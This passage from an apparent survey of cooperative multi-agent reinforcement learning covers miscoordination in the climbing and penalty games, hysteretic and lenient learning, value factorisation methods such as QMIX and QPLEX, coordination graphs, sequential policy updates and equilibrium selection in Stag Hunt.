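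Optimism makes ties worse, because an optimistic agent values both a and c at 10 in the penalty game, whatever its partner actually does. Distributed Q-learning therefore adds a second rule that an agent changes its policy only when another action's estimate becomes strictly higher than that of its current action. If the agents play (a, a) before (c, c), both adopt a at the same moment, and neither switches when (c, c) later earns 10 as well.

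The method provably finds an optimal joint policy in every team game with deterministic rewards and transitions, provided that the agents keep exploring and their estimates start low enough. They can start at the lowest possible return, for example. An estimate that starts too high can never come down. The tie-breaking rule works only if all agents follow it, so it doesn't prevent miscoordination when one agent learns by another method.

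### Why noise misleads optimists

A low reward may come from a partner's exploration or from chance, but optimistic learners treat every low reward as a partner's mistake. Suppose the reward for (b, b) in the climbing game is 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always 7. The average is unchanged, but the highest reward is now 14, so distributed Q-learning eventually values b at 14 and stops choosing a.

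Random transitions have the same effect. If an action leads to a state worth 100 one time in ten and to a state worth 0 otherwise, its average value before discounting is 10, but an optimistic learner records 100.

Matignon and colleagues showed how agents with a shared reward can miscoordinate in a game with several states. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe route with a reward of 7 and a state where both agents must match actions to reach the best outcome. A mismatch there brings a penalty of 100. An untrained pair mismatches half the time, so the riskier route looks far worse than the safe one. Ordinary Q-learning found the best route in only 6 per cent of 200 trials, while distributed Q-learning found it in all of them. When the safe reward became 14 or 0 with equal probability, distributed Q-learning never found the best route.

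### Hysteretic and lenient learning

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, learns slowly from bad results instead of ignoring them. With δ = r + γ maxᵤ Qᵢ(s′, u) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), the update is

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + αδ if δ ≥ 0, and Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + βδ if δ < 0, with β < α.

Setting β = α gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting β = 0 ignores bad results. Suppose β is a tenth of α and the steps are small. Against a uniformly random partner in the original climbing game, agent 1's estimates for a, b and c settle near 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2, and agent 2's settle near 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4, so both agents now prefer a.

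Choosing β is difficult. In the climbing game, both agents prefer a at the start only if β is less than α/7. But if (b, b) pays 14 or 0 and the agents keep playing it, their estimate of its value settles near 14/(1 + β/α). For β = α/10, this is 12.7, which is above both the true average of 7 and the 11 that (a, a) pays. The estimate falls below 11 only if β is more than 3α/11. No fixed ratio β/α meets both conditions, so success depends on whether the agents settle on a before they have played (b, b) often enough to overvalue it.

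Lenient learning avoids a fixed ratio by starting optimistic and gradually moving to averages. In Wei and Luke's version, LMRL2, each action has a temperature T(a) that starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5 per cent each time the agent uses the action. The agent:

1. Chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(a)/T̄), where T̄ is the average temperature of its actions.
2. Always updates its estimate if the result is at least as good as expected.
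3. Updates after a worse result only with probability 1 − exp(−1/(θT(a))), where θ controls how long leniency lasts.
4. Stops exploring and always takes the best-looking action once T̄ falls below 2.

With θ = 1, the agent initially uses only 2 per cent of bad results to update its estimate of an action's value. This share rises to 22 per cent after the agent has used the action 500 times and 95 per cent after 1,000. Most early bad results come from partners that are still exploring, while later ones are more likely to reflect the game itself.

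Stopping exploration suddenly keeps exploratory actions from pulling the agents away from a good joint policy. In one run on a noisy climbing game without this stop, both agents ranked action a highest after about 2,000 rounds, but continued exploration made them switch to (c, c) at around round 2,500. In games with several states, LMRL2 also passes some of the next state's temperature back to the current one. Agents often visit early states much more than later ones, and without this step they would stop being lenient in the early states before learning what the later ones were worth.

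Matignon and colleagues and Wei and Luke support the hysteretic and lenient methods with experiments rather than with a theorem guaranteeing the best equilibrium.

### Early success rates

Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times per game. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with the optimal joint action. In the noisy versions of the climbing game, some or all joint actions have two possible rewards whose average is the reward in the original game.

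| Method | Penalty game | Climbing game | Climbing, partly noisy | Climbing, fully noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 100.0 | 16.6 | 18.2 | 17.6 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 28.2 | 38.7 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.5 | 25.6 |
| Lenient learning (LMRL2) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 90.2 |

These figures are close to best-case because Wei and Luke tuned each method separately for each game. Even then, lenient learning reached the optimal policy in only 73 per cent of runs in a game where random transitions made good actions in earlier states look bad. The other methods did so in 23 to 53 per cent of runs.

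Exploration settings can matter as much as the learning method. Matignon and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learning on the penalty game with k = −100, multiplying an exploration temperature by a constant factor after every round. With a factor of 0.9, none of 1,000 trials reached an optimal joint action. With 0.997, 97 per cent did, but with 0.998 only 73 per cent did. The penalty game may be easier than the climbing game because an agent that switches away from (b, b) while the other stays gets 0 instead of −30.

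No method was best in every test. In a pursuit game where two predators had to catch a randomly moving prey together, hysteretic learners caught it about 40 times per 1,000 steps, compared with about 25 for distributed Q-learners. With four predators that saw only each other's rough direction and distance, distributed Q-learning failed to coordinate, while ordinary Q-learning did fairly well.

### Why PPO can do well on cooperative benchmarks

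Later results with neural networks seem to conflict with these failures. In 2020, de Witt and colleagues reported that independent PPO, in which each agent learns with its own value estimates, matched or beat methods with centralised training on several maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where a team of units fights an army controlled by the game. In 2021, Yu and colleagues tested independent PPO and MAPPO on simple particle worlds, StarCraft, a football simulator and the card game Hanabi. MAPPO is a version of PPO whose critic can use information from the whole team during training. With little tuning, PPO often matched or beat more specialised methods in final returns and data efficiency.

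These successes do not show that PPO overcomes relative overgeneralisation, because a benchmark can require teamwork without imposing a large penalty for failed attempts at it. In Simple Spread, one of the particle worlds, agents have to cover a set of landmarks. The shared reward falls gradually with the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, and a collision reduces an agent's reward by only 1. Many assignments of agents to landmarks would cover them equally well, but the agents' starting positions usually make one assignment better than the others. An agent that moves towards an uncovered landmark raises the reward even if the others are still moving at random. In StarCraft, a unit that attacks alone still does some damage and earns some reward. Neither game has an equivalent of the −30 penalty for trying the best action before one's partner does.

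The StarCraft maps are also predictable. In 2022, Ellis and colleagues found that policies given only the time step could win a substantial share of battles on many of them, and introduced a second version with more randomness. In 2025, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested algorithms on a wider range of cooperative tasks and found that many of the leading algorithms on StarCraft and football could do worse than standard baselines on other tasks.

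The matrix games test the two causes of miscoordination more directly. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) includes both as games repeated for 25 steps, with penalties from 0 to −100. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) uses the same games to test OptiMAPPO, a version of MAPPO that reduces or removes the effect of worse-than-expected results on the policy. Divided by 25, its returns give these average rewards per step:

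| Game | Three other methods | OptiMAPPO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 6 to 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Penalty, k = 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty, k = −25 to −100 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

All four methods solved the penalty game when ties were the only difficulty. With a penalty of 25 or more, the three methods other than OptiMAPPO reached only the safe reward of 2. OptiMAPPO's underlying method, which lacks the optimistic update, also stopped at a local optimum in the climbing game. The rewards in these games are deterministic, so the comparison does not test whether noise would mislead OptiMAPPO as it misleads optimistic Q-learning.

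Researchers still use the climbing game. *QSIM* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce overestimated action values, uses it to test whether agents can escape local optima.

### Testing trained teams for coordination failures

Average returns can hide starting positions from which a trained team does badly. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to find such positions without playing out every episode. Agents trained on a shared reward should expect roughly the same return from the same state. Their method, DisQ, measures the disagreement as

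D(s) = Σ | maxₐ Qᵢ(s, a) − maxₐ Qⱼ(s, a) |, summed over all pairs of agents i and j,

where each agent calculates its values from its own observation. If one agent expects a return of 100 and another expects 20, D is 80. DisQ runs an episode only if D at the starting position exceeds a threshold, which Gross and colleagues set at the 90th percentile of the values in 25 calibration episodes.

The experiments covered teams of two to six Q-learning agents in four environments, with either one shared network or separate networks. Each testing method had a budget of 1,000 episodes, and each experiment ran 25 times. An episode counted as a failure if its return was in roughly the lowest 5 per cent of returns that the same team got from random starting positions.

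DisQ worked best in a game where one agent describes a target and the other has to find it. For agents with separate networks, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes, while a genetic algorithm that searched for bad starting positions found 2,691 in the same number. Combined with DisQ, the genetic algorithm found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, a rate of 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random testing.

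DisQ did not always have this advantage. In Simple Spread with three agents and a shared network, adding DisQ to random testing lowered the failure rate from 5.0 to 3.4 per cent. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, DisQ made no useful difference, and 63 to 85 per cent of failures showed no large disagreement at any step. Disagreement may also appear too late for DisQ to use. In Simple Spread with two agents and separate networks, disagreement exceeded the threshold at the start of 22 per cent of failed episodes and only later in another 60 per cent.

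A low return doesn't prove that the agents miscoordinated, because one agent may have acted badly. Gross and colleagues checked how often low returns coincided with visible coordination problems. In Simple Spread with separate networks, agents collided in 48 per cent of failed episodes and 22 per cent of the others. DisQ also needs each agent's own action values. PPO does not provide these, and MAPPO usually has a shared critic, so DisQ cannot test the teams that do best on many benchmarks.

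Agents can also expect the same return and still miscoordinate. In the penalty game, two optimistic learners may both expect 10 while one plays a and the other plays c, so D is zero. D is also close to zero if both agents in the climbing game have settled on (b, b), because each expects about 7. That team's returns wouldn't count as failures either, because the failure threshold is based on the team's own results rather than on the 11 it could have earned.

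## Making simultaneous choices depend on each other

Some tasks are hard for a team whose members randomise independently. Suppose exactly K of N identical agents have to act, as when three of ten drones have to climb to relay a signal. The drones can't exchange messages, and each climbs with the same probability p. The chance that exactly K climb is

C(N, K) pᴷ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᴷ,

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K agents out of N. This chance is highest at p = K/N. For N = 10 and K = 3 it is 120 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.27, so the best common policy fails almost three times out of four. With 100 drones and 30 places, it fails more than nine times out of ten.

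The drones can escape this limit in three ways:

- **Fixed roles.** If the drones have numbers, drones 1 to 3 can always climb, and the team never fails.
- **Shared randomness.** A common random seed can pick one of the 120 possible groups each time, which spreads the work. The drones still need numbers to know who is in the group.
- **Communication.** Each drone can draw a private random number and broadcast it, and the three with the highest numbers climb. This works even if the drones start out identical.

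Giving each drone a fixed role is still a product policy, so the limit comes from giving every drone the same random policy. When all agents see the state, a team game always has a deterministic optimal joint policy, which the agents can play without correlation. Shared randomness cannot raise the best possible reward, because the average reward over seeds is never higher than the reward from the best seed.

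Fixed roles can fail when agents have private information. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which each of six agents sees only its own random signal between 0 and 1, and the two with the highest signals must act. Fixed roles pick the right pair one time in 15. If every agent acts when its signal is above 2/3, the team succeeds 32.9 per cent of the time. If the agents can share their signals, they can succeed every time.

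Some methods for coordinating a team link the agents' choices only during training, after which each agent acts alone. Others also have the agents exchange information before each action.

### Factored value functions

In centralised training, a program that sees every agent's observations and actions trains the whole team, but the agents may act separately afterwards. Value factorisation is a common approach of this kind. It learns a team value Q(s, a) built from separate functions Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), and requires that the agents' individual best actions together form the best joint action:

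argmax Q(s, a) = ( argmax Q₁(s, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(s, aₙ) ).

Researchers call this the individual-global-max (IGM) condition. Ten agents with five actions each then compare 50 numbers in total instead of nearly ten million.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced the simplest version, VDN, in which the team value is the sum of the agents' values. Suppose two agents get 1 if both press a button and 0 otherwise. No sum fits these rewards exactly. If all four joint actions are equally common in the data, the closest sum gives 0.75 when both press, 0.25 when only one does and −0.25 when neither does. Both agents still prefer to press, even though these values are wrong.

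QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network that has no negative weights, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. It can represent the button game exactly, for example as the smaller of Q₁ and Q₂. But *QMIX* (2018) notes that the method cannot exactly represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do in the same step. If agents see only part of the state, it may also be unable to represent the optimal values, according to *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

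*QTRAN* (2019) drops both restrictions. It learns an unrestricted joint value, a value Qᵢ for each agent, and a correction V that depends only on the state. The sum Q₁ + … + Qₙ + V must equal the joint value when every agent takes its preferred action, and must be at least the joint value for every other joint action. The agents' preferred actions maximise the sum, so no other joint action can have a higher joint value.

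QPLEX gives each agent an advantage for each action, which is zero for its preferred action and negative for the others. It adds these advantages up with positive weights that can depend on the joint action. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) ranks QPLEX above QMIX and QMIX above VDN by the range of value functions they can represent. QPLEX can represent every value function that meets the IGM condition.

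### The XOR game

In the XOR game, two agents each choose action 1 or 2 and receive a reward of 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no method that follows the IGM condition can represent this game. If agent 1 prefers action 1, the condition rules out (2, 1), which is also optimal. If neither agent has a preference, all four joint actions must have the same value. When Fu and colleagues fitted VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to the four payoffs with six random seeds, none reached zero error.

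The proof requires the individual choices to produce every optimal joint action, but a team needs only one and can play well even if its value estimates are wrong. Suppose agent 1 usually plays 1, agent 2 usually plays 2, and each tries its other action 5 per cent of the time. VDN then estimates the value of (1, 2) as 0.995 and that of (2, 1) as −0.805, although both are worth 1. Each agent still prefers its usual action, so the team keeps earning the reward.

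Sharing one policy causes a worse failure when two agents must choose different actions. If both choose action 1 with probability α, they differ with probability 2α(1 − α), which is never above 0.5. Fu and colleagues proved that policy gradient can learn an optimal joint policy when each agent has a separate policy. Many programs train one network for all agents to save memory, and giving that network the agent's number as an input also removes the limit. Without that input, the chance of success falls quickly as the team grows. Kuba and colleagues showed in 2022 that if one half of a team of n agents must play one action and the other half must play the second, a shared policy succeeds with probability at most 2/2ⁿ, which is about 0.2 per cent for ten agents.

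### Where value factorisation settles

Even a method that can represent the right values may not learn them. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse games such as this one, which resembles the climbing game:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 8 | −12 | −12 |
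| Agent 1: b | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 1: c | −12 | 0 | 5 |

If all joint actions are equally common in the data, the best fit available to QMIX assigns (c, c) its true value of 5 and assigns −8 to every joint action that includes a. This fit has a mean squared error of 36.2, compared with 45.6 for the best fit that ranks (a, a) first. A perfectly trained QMIX therefore chooses (c, c) and earns 5 instead of 8.

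More flexible methods have a feedback problem. The agents' current preferences affect which data they collect and, in some methods, how much weight each joint action gets in the fit. The new fit then changes the preferences. Tao and colleagues call a joint action stable if the agents still prefer it after a fit based on that preference. They found that QPLEX can have several stable joint actions besides the optimal one. In weighted QMIX, which gives less weight to joint actions that look worse than the current choice, the optimal joint action may not be stable, so the agents can find it and then stop choosing it.

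Their method, multi-round value factorisation (MRVF), makes worse actions unstable. In the table above, the first round might settle on (c, c). The second round subtracts 5 from every payoff and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves 3 at (a, a) and zero elsewhere. A monotone function can represent the resulting table, so the agents choose (a, a). They stop when another round brings no improvement.

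Tao and colleagues tested MRVF in a game where eight predators chase prey and at least two must capture it together. The penalty for attempting a capture alone was 0, 2 or 5. All methods did well without a penalty. As the penalty rose, most earlier methods learned to avoid captures and had returns near zero, while MRVF did best even at a penalty of 5. Simple methods were more competitive on maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where a change in one unit's action usually matters little. Counting near-ties, MRVF was best on six maps, QMIX on three, and QPLEX and QTRAN on one each. QTRAN was worst on five maps and QPLEX on three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the choice between these methods as a trade-off between expressiveness, stability and decentralised execution.

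MRVF has an advantage over QMIX. Every agent needs to know the previous round's joint action before starting a new round, and deciding when to stop requires a joint value function. Tao and colleagues describe the method as a form of communication. Their results therefore don't show how well agents could do without exchanging messages.

QMIX satisfies the IGM condition even with neural-network approximation, because the network's structure enforces it whatever the weights are, but optimality is no longer guaranteed. Tao and colleagues' proof that each round improves on the last assumes that QMIX finds the best possible fit and that exploration is rare enough. MRVF also relies on a learned joint value function, and errors in that function can make a worse action look like an improvement.

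### Coordination graphs

A coordination graph links agents whose choices interact and gives each link its own payoffs:

Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + Σ Qᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ), with the second sum over linked pairs.

A single link represents the XOR game exactly. Garrido-Merchán notes that the pairwise form is exact whenever each part of the payoff involves only two agents. Linking all 45 pairs of ten agents with five actions each takes 45 × 25 = 1,125 payoffs per state.

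Pairwise payoffs cannot represent every team game. Gupta and colleagues give the example of three agents who earn 1 if an even number of them act and 0 otherwise. The rewards total 4 across the four joint actions where an even number act, and 0 across the other four. If the reward were a sum of pairwise payoffs, the two totals would be equal, because each payoff ignores at least one agent, and changing that agent's action switches the number acting between even and odd without changing the payoff.

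The agents can use a message-passing algorithm called Max-Sum to choose a joint action without checking every possible one. Suppose agents 1 and 2 earn 1 for choosing different lanes, agents 2 and 3 earn 1 for choosing the same lane, and agent 3 earns an extra 0.2 in lane 2.

1. Agent 3 tells agent 2 the best total available on its side: 1 if agent 2 takes lane 1, and 1.2 if it takes lane 2.
2. Agent 2 adds what it can earn with agent 1 and tells agent 1 the best total for each of agent 1's lanes: 2.2 for lane 1 and 2 for lane 2.
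3. Messages also travel the other way, so agents 2 and 3 can make the same comparison.
4. Agent 1 takes lane 1, and agents 2 and 3 take lane 2, for the maximum total of 2.2.

If the graph has no cycles, Max-Sum finds the exact best joint action. In graphs with cycles, finding the best joint action is NP-hard in general, and Max-Sum may not converge. Even without cycles, agents need a consistent way to break ties. In the XOR game, both agents learn that each of their actions can lead to a reward of 1, and if they break the tie separately, they may choose the same action and miss the reward. Adding the same small random numbers to both agents' copies of the payoffs would break the tie the same way for both.

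### The error from overlapping pairs

Learning each pair's values separately causes another error. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) studies a method in which each pair learns as if it could always choose its own best future actions, even though an agent in several pairs can take only one action at a time.

Let G be the largest amount, in any state, by which the sum of the pairs' separate maximum values exceeds the highest joint total. The overlap error is β = γG/(1 − γ), and the error in the learned joint values is at most

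β/(1 − γ) + ε/(1 − γ) + O(1/√m),

where ε is the error from message passing and m is the number of samples. The bound assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and that the team reward is a sum of pairwise rewards.

For example, suppose three agents repeatedly choose 1 or 2, and each pair earns 1 when its members differ. Each pair's future reward is estimated as 1 per step forever, which is worth 10 when γ = 0.9, so the three estimates total 30. At most two pairs can differ at once, so the true maximum is 20. The learned value of the best joint action is 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, an error of 9. With G = 1, β is also 9, but the first term of the bound is 90 because it divides by 1 − γ a second time. The agents still choose correctly because all joint actions are overvalued by the same amount in this game.

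Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested the method on Simple Spread, the landmark-covering game, with 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents. One network, shared by all pairs of agents, predicted coverage and collisions separately, and a weight λ set how much avoiding collisions mattered when agents chose their actions. Ten agents with 25 actions each have about 9.5 × 10¹³ joint actions, but ten rounds of Max-Sum over the 45 pairs take roughly 280,000 operations.

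With three agents, moderate values of λ gave 70 to 82 per cent coverage with 93 to 99 per cent safety. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues report that, at any given safety level, the best settings of λ gave at least as much coverage as independent Q-learning, QMIX, two versions of MAPPO and an earlier coordination-graph method. With ten agents, ordinary MAPPO reached similar coverage at some settings, but its results varied more. A single coordination-graph model could offer many trade-offs between coverage and safety, while each competing model offered only one.

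With neural networks, the bound gains another term for approximation error, and convergence is only to a neighbourhood of a solution. The bound also applies only loosely to the experiments, because coverage depends on which agent is nearest to each landmark and so isn't a sum of pairwise rewards when there are three or more agents. The researchers count this discrepancy as part of β but don't measure it.

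### Updating agents in turn

Agents can also coordinate their learning and then act without messages. Kuba and colleagues introduced two such methods in 2022, HATRPO and HAPPO, multi-agent versions of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and PPO. All agents act at once, but after collecting data they update their policies one after another, as in the sequential updates for potential games. Each agent takes into account the changes made by the agents before it.

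The method rests on a decomposition of the joint advantage, meaning the advantage of a whole joint action over the current policies:

A(s, a) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₂ | a₁) + … + Aₙ(s, aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Each term is the gain in expected return from one agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it and with later agents still following their current policies. The decomposition holds for any order of agents because each term starts from the expected return that the previous term ended at.

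In the game with payoffs 8, 3 and 5 on the diagonal, two agents who choose uniformly earn −3.56 on average. If agent 1 chooses c, the average rises to −2.33, a gain of 1.22. If agent 2 then also chooses c, the reward rises to 5, a further gain of 7.33. The two gains add up to the joint advantage of 8.56.

The proof that updates never lower the team's return starts from a bound used in TRPO:

J(π′) ≥ J(π) + L − CD.

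J is the expected return, and L is the total discounted advantage of the new policies' actions in the states that the old policies visit. D is the largest divergence between the old and new policies in any state, and C = 4γM/(1 − γ)², where M is the largest absolute advantage. The decomposition splits L into one term per agent, and for product policies the divergence is at most the sum of the agents' separate divergences. The agents then proceed as follows:

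1. Agent 1 chooses the policy that maximises its own term minus its own penalty.
2. Agent 2 does the same, using agent 1's new policy to calculate its term.
3. The remaining agents follow in order.

If an agent keeps its old policy, its term and its penalty are both zero. Each agent's best choice therefore contributes at least zero, so the team's return cannot fall.

Kuba and colleagues also proved that the limit points of this idealised procedure are Nash equilibria, but relative overgeneralisation can lead it to a poor one. In the same game, starting from uniform play, action a has an advantage of −1.78 for agent 1, although agent 2 could then gain 13.33 by choosing a too. Agent 1 therefore moves towards c, agent 2 follows, and they earn 5. To reach 8, one agent would have to switch first, lowering the reward to −12, which the guarantee rules out.

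Kuba and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots in which different agents controlled the joints, including a humanoid with 17 agents. Both generally outperformed MAPPO on these robots, but the results on StarCraft maps were closer. Fu and colleagues also credit sequential updates with improving policy gradient methods.

The guarantee does not hold for the neural-network versions, HATRPO and HAPPO. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, C is 39,600, so the penalty would allow only tiny updates. HATRPO instead limits the average divergence, HAPPO clips large changes in action probabilities, and both use estimated advantages. Because of these approximations, their updates can lower the return.

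### Choosing actions in an internal order

A team can also decide in sequence before it acts simultaneously. The agents choose their actions one at a time, each taking earlier choices into account, and then carry them out together. The joint policy is

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) … πₙ(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

This form can represent any distribution over joint actions. In the XOR game, agent 1 can choose either action with probability 1/2 and agent 2 can choose the action agent 1 did not, so one policy covers both optima. Fu and colleagues proposed policies of this form to learn varied behaviour that a single product policy cannot represent.

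Leader-follower actor-critic methods apply the idea to two agents. The follower learns a best response to each of the leader's actions, and the leader learns the value of each action given that response. Once the follower has learned its responses, the penalty for a mismatch no longer matters, as in the climbing game when one agent sees the other's choice first.

The Multi-Agent Transformer (Wen et al., 2022) extends this to larger teams. An encoder processes all the agents' observations, and a decoder produces the actions one by one, basing each on the observations and the actions already chosen. Training uses the same advantage decomposition as HAPPO and can process all agents in parallel because the recorded actions are already known. At execution, the decoder must produce each action before it can compute the next.

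Action-Graph Policies (AGP), the method of Gupta and colleagues, avoid this wait. AGP creates a node for every possible action of every agent, so six agents with two actions each have 12 nodes. A neural network passes information between the nodes and gives each agent a summary of how its actions relate to the others'. All agents then choose at once. The methods need different information at execution:

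| Method | What an agent needs besides its own observation |
|---|---|
| Leader-follower | the leader's action, for the follower |
| Fu and colleagues' ordered policies | the actions of all earlier agents |
| Multi-Agent Transformer | all observations and the actions of all earlier agents |
| AGP | encoded observations from all agents, but no chosen actions |

Agents don't always have to send this information. If they all see the same state, have copies of one another's policies and share a random seed, each can compute the earlier choices itself. They need messages when their observations are private or they draw random numbers separately.

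Gupta and colleagues tested AGP on the task where the two agents with the highest of six signals must act. They trained each method in five runs of three million one-step episodes. AGP chose the right pair 95.7 per cent of the time, while the other methods ranged from 23.2 per cent for QMIX to 45.0 per cent for a deep coordination graph. When they removed the connections between different agents' actions, AGP did no better than independent methods.

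Much of this advantage may come from communication. AGP's network receives all six signals, and an agent with access to all of them can check whether its own is among the top two. Removing the connections between agents also removes that information, so the test does not separate the benefit of sharing signals from the benefit of modelling actions. Gupta and colleagues attribute the coordination graph's score above the 32.9 per cent limit partly to chance and to training effects. Another possible reason is that its agents can pass messages, in which case the limit does not apply.

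AGP can represent a wider range of policies than those based only on each agent's own observation, but its agents still randomise independently given all the observations. Gupta and colleagues' proof that AGP can pick one of N identical agents at random relies on a shared random variable, which the network's deterministic calculations don't supply. AGP also gives agents with identical observations the same action probabilities. It would therefore succeed at most half the time in the XOR game, unless the observations included something to distinguish the agents, such as an ID number.

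AGP also had the highest final return in all six particle-world tasks that Gupta and colleagues tried, which involved movement and communication over many steps. Their theorems concern which policies AGP can represent and don't guarantee that a neural network will learn them. Training may also fail to find the best joint action with ordered policies, even though they can represent it. If the follower in the climbing game rarely sees the leader choose a, it may never learn to respond with a, and the leader will keep avoiding a.

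## Which of several equilibria the agents reach

Most of the convergence results in earlier sections guarantee that agents reach some equilibrium, without specifying which one. In a game with several equilibria, the outcome depends on where the agents start, how they learn and whether they trained together.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Take a version of Stag Hunt in which hare pays 3 instead of the earlier 2:

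| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunter 1: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag gives an average reward of 4p and hunting hare gives 3, so hunting stag is better only if p is above 3/4.

The stag equilibrium is payoff dominant, because both hunters get more there than in the other equilibrium. The hare equilibrium is risk dominant, a concept John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988. In a two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger. Each hunter would lose 1 by deviating from the stag equilibrium and 3 by deviating from the hare equilibrium, so the products are 1 and 9. In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant action is also the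 better one against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Here that action is hare, which gives 3 compared with an average of 2 for stag. If hare gave 2, both products would be 4 and neither equilibrium would be risk dominant.

As in the climbing game, the risk disappears if hunter 2 sees hunter 1's choice before choosing, because hunter 2 would then hunt stag whenever hunter 1 does.

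### How the starting policy decides

Let p and q be the hunters' probabilities of choosing stag. With a step size of 0.1, gradient play gives

p ← p + 0.1(4q − 3), q ← q + 0.1(4p − 3),

with results kept between 0 and 1 as before. Until a probability reaches 0 or 1, each update shrinks the gap between p and q by 40 per cent and moves their sum 40 per cent further from 1.5. The hunters therefore end up hunting stag if p + q starts above 1.5, and hare if it starts below. From (0.9, 0.65) they reach stag, although hunter 2 starts below the threshold of 3/4. From (0.9, 0.55) they reach hare. If every starting point is equally likely, they reach stag one time in eight.

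Neural-network policies usually start close to uniform, which is well inside the region where agents learn to hunt hare. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022) explain many algorithms' failures this way in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Relative overgeneralisation draws each agent towards the safe action, which makes the risky action even less attractive to the other. An entropy bonus can prolong the problem by keeping policies near uniform early in training.

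### Rare mistakes and stochastic stability

Agents that never stop exploring can leave any equilibrium by mistake. Over a long enough time, their starting policy stops mattering, and where they spend their time depends on how easily mistakes lead out of each equilibrium. A joint action is stochastically stable if the share of time the agents spend playing it does not shrink to zero as the rate of mistakes goes to zero.

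Log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993, is the standard example. In each round, one randomly chosen agent revises its action while the others repeat theirs. The agent picks action a with probability proportional to exp(βu(a)), where u(a) is the reward it would get from a if the others kept their current actions. A larger β makes mistakes, meaning actions that don't maximize u, less likely.

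In a potential game, the long-run share of rounds that the agents spend at each joint action is proportional to exp(βφ), where φ is the potential. As β grows, play concentrates on the joint actions with the highest potential. In Stag Hunt, φ is 1 when both hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare and 0 otherwise, which gives these shares:

| β | Both stag | Both hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 55% |
| 1 | 11% | 81% |
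| 2 | 1.8% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

Log-linear learning therefore selects the risk-dominant equilibrium here. Garrido-Merchán obtains the same result for a Stag Hunt in which a lone stag hunter gets 1, and notes that more samples or a larger network would not lead the agents to the better equilibrium.

Selection can take a very long time. A hunter loses 1 in payoff by abandoning a joint stag hunt and 3 by abandoning a joint hare hunt. At β = 5, hunters who start at stag take about 300 rounds on average to reach hare, while those who start at hare take about 6.6 million to reach stag. In a training run of a million rounds, hunters who start at hare will probably never reach stag, whatever the long-run shares are.

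In a team game the potential is the shared reward, so log-linear learning favours the best joint action. In the climbing game, where Q-learners get stuck at (b, b) with a reward of 7, log-linear learners with β = 1 spend 97 per cent of rounds at (a, a), where the reward is 11. They avoid getting stuck at (b, b) because they compare actions against the partner's current action instead of averaging over the partner's exploration. Log-linear learning requires each agent to know what reward its untried actions would have earned.

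The result also depends on agents revising one at a time. The two drivers from the section on potential games each get 1 alone on a route and 0.4 when they share one. If both drivers revise in every round, and each chooses the worse route with probability m, they switch from splitting up to sharing only when exactly one of them makes a mistake, which has probability 2m(1 − m). Switching back also requires exactly one mistake, so it has the same probability. In the long run they share a route half the time, however rare mistakes are, even though splitting up has the higher potential.

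### Selection rules in games with several states

Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended these rules to Markov games with H steps. Their framework has two parts. A critic estimates every agent's value for each joint action at each state and step. An actor treats those values as the payoffs of a one-step game and applies a classical selection rule to it. Each iteration works backwards from the last step:

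1. At every state, the actor draws a new joint action from the selection rule, given the previous joint action and the critic's current values.
2. The critic sets each state's value to the average, over all iterations so far, of the values of the joint actions that the actor chose there.
3. The critic adds immediate rewards to the expected values of the next states, which gives the payoffs for the step before.

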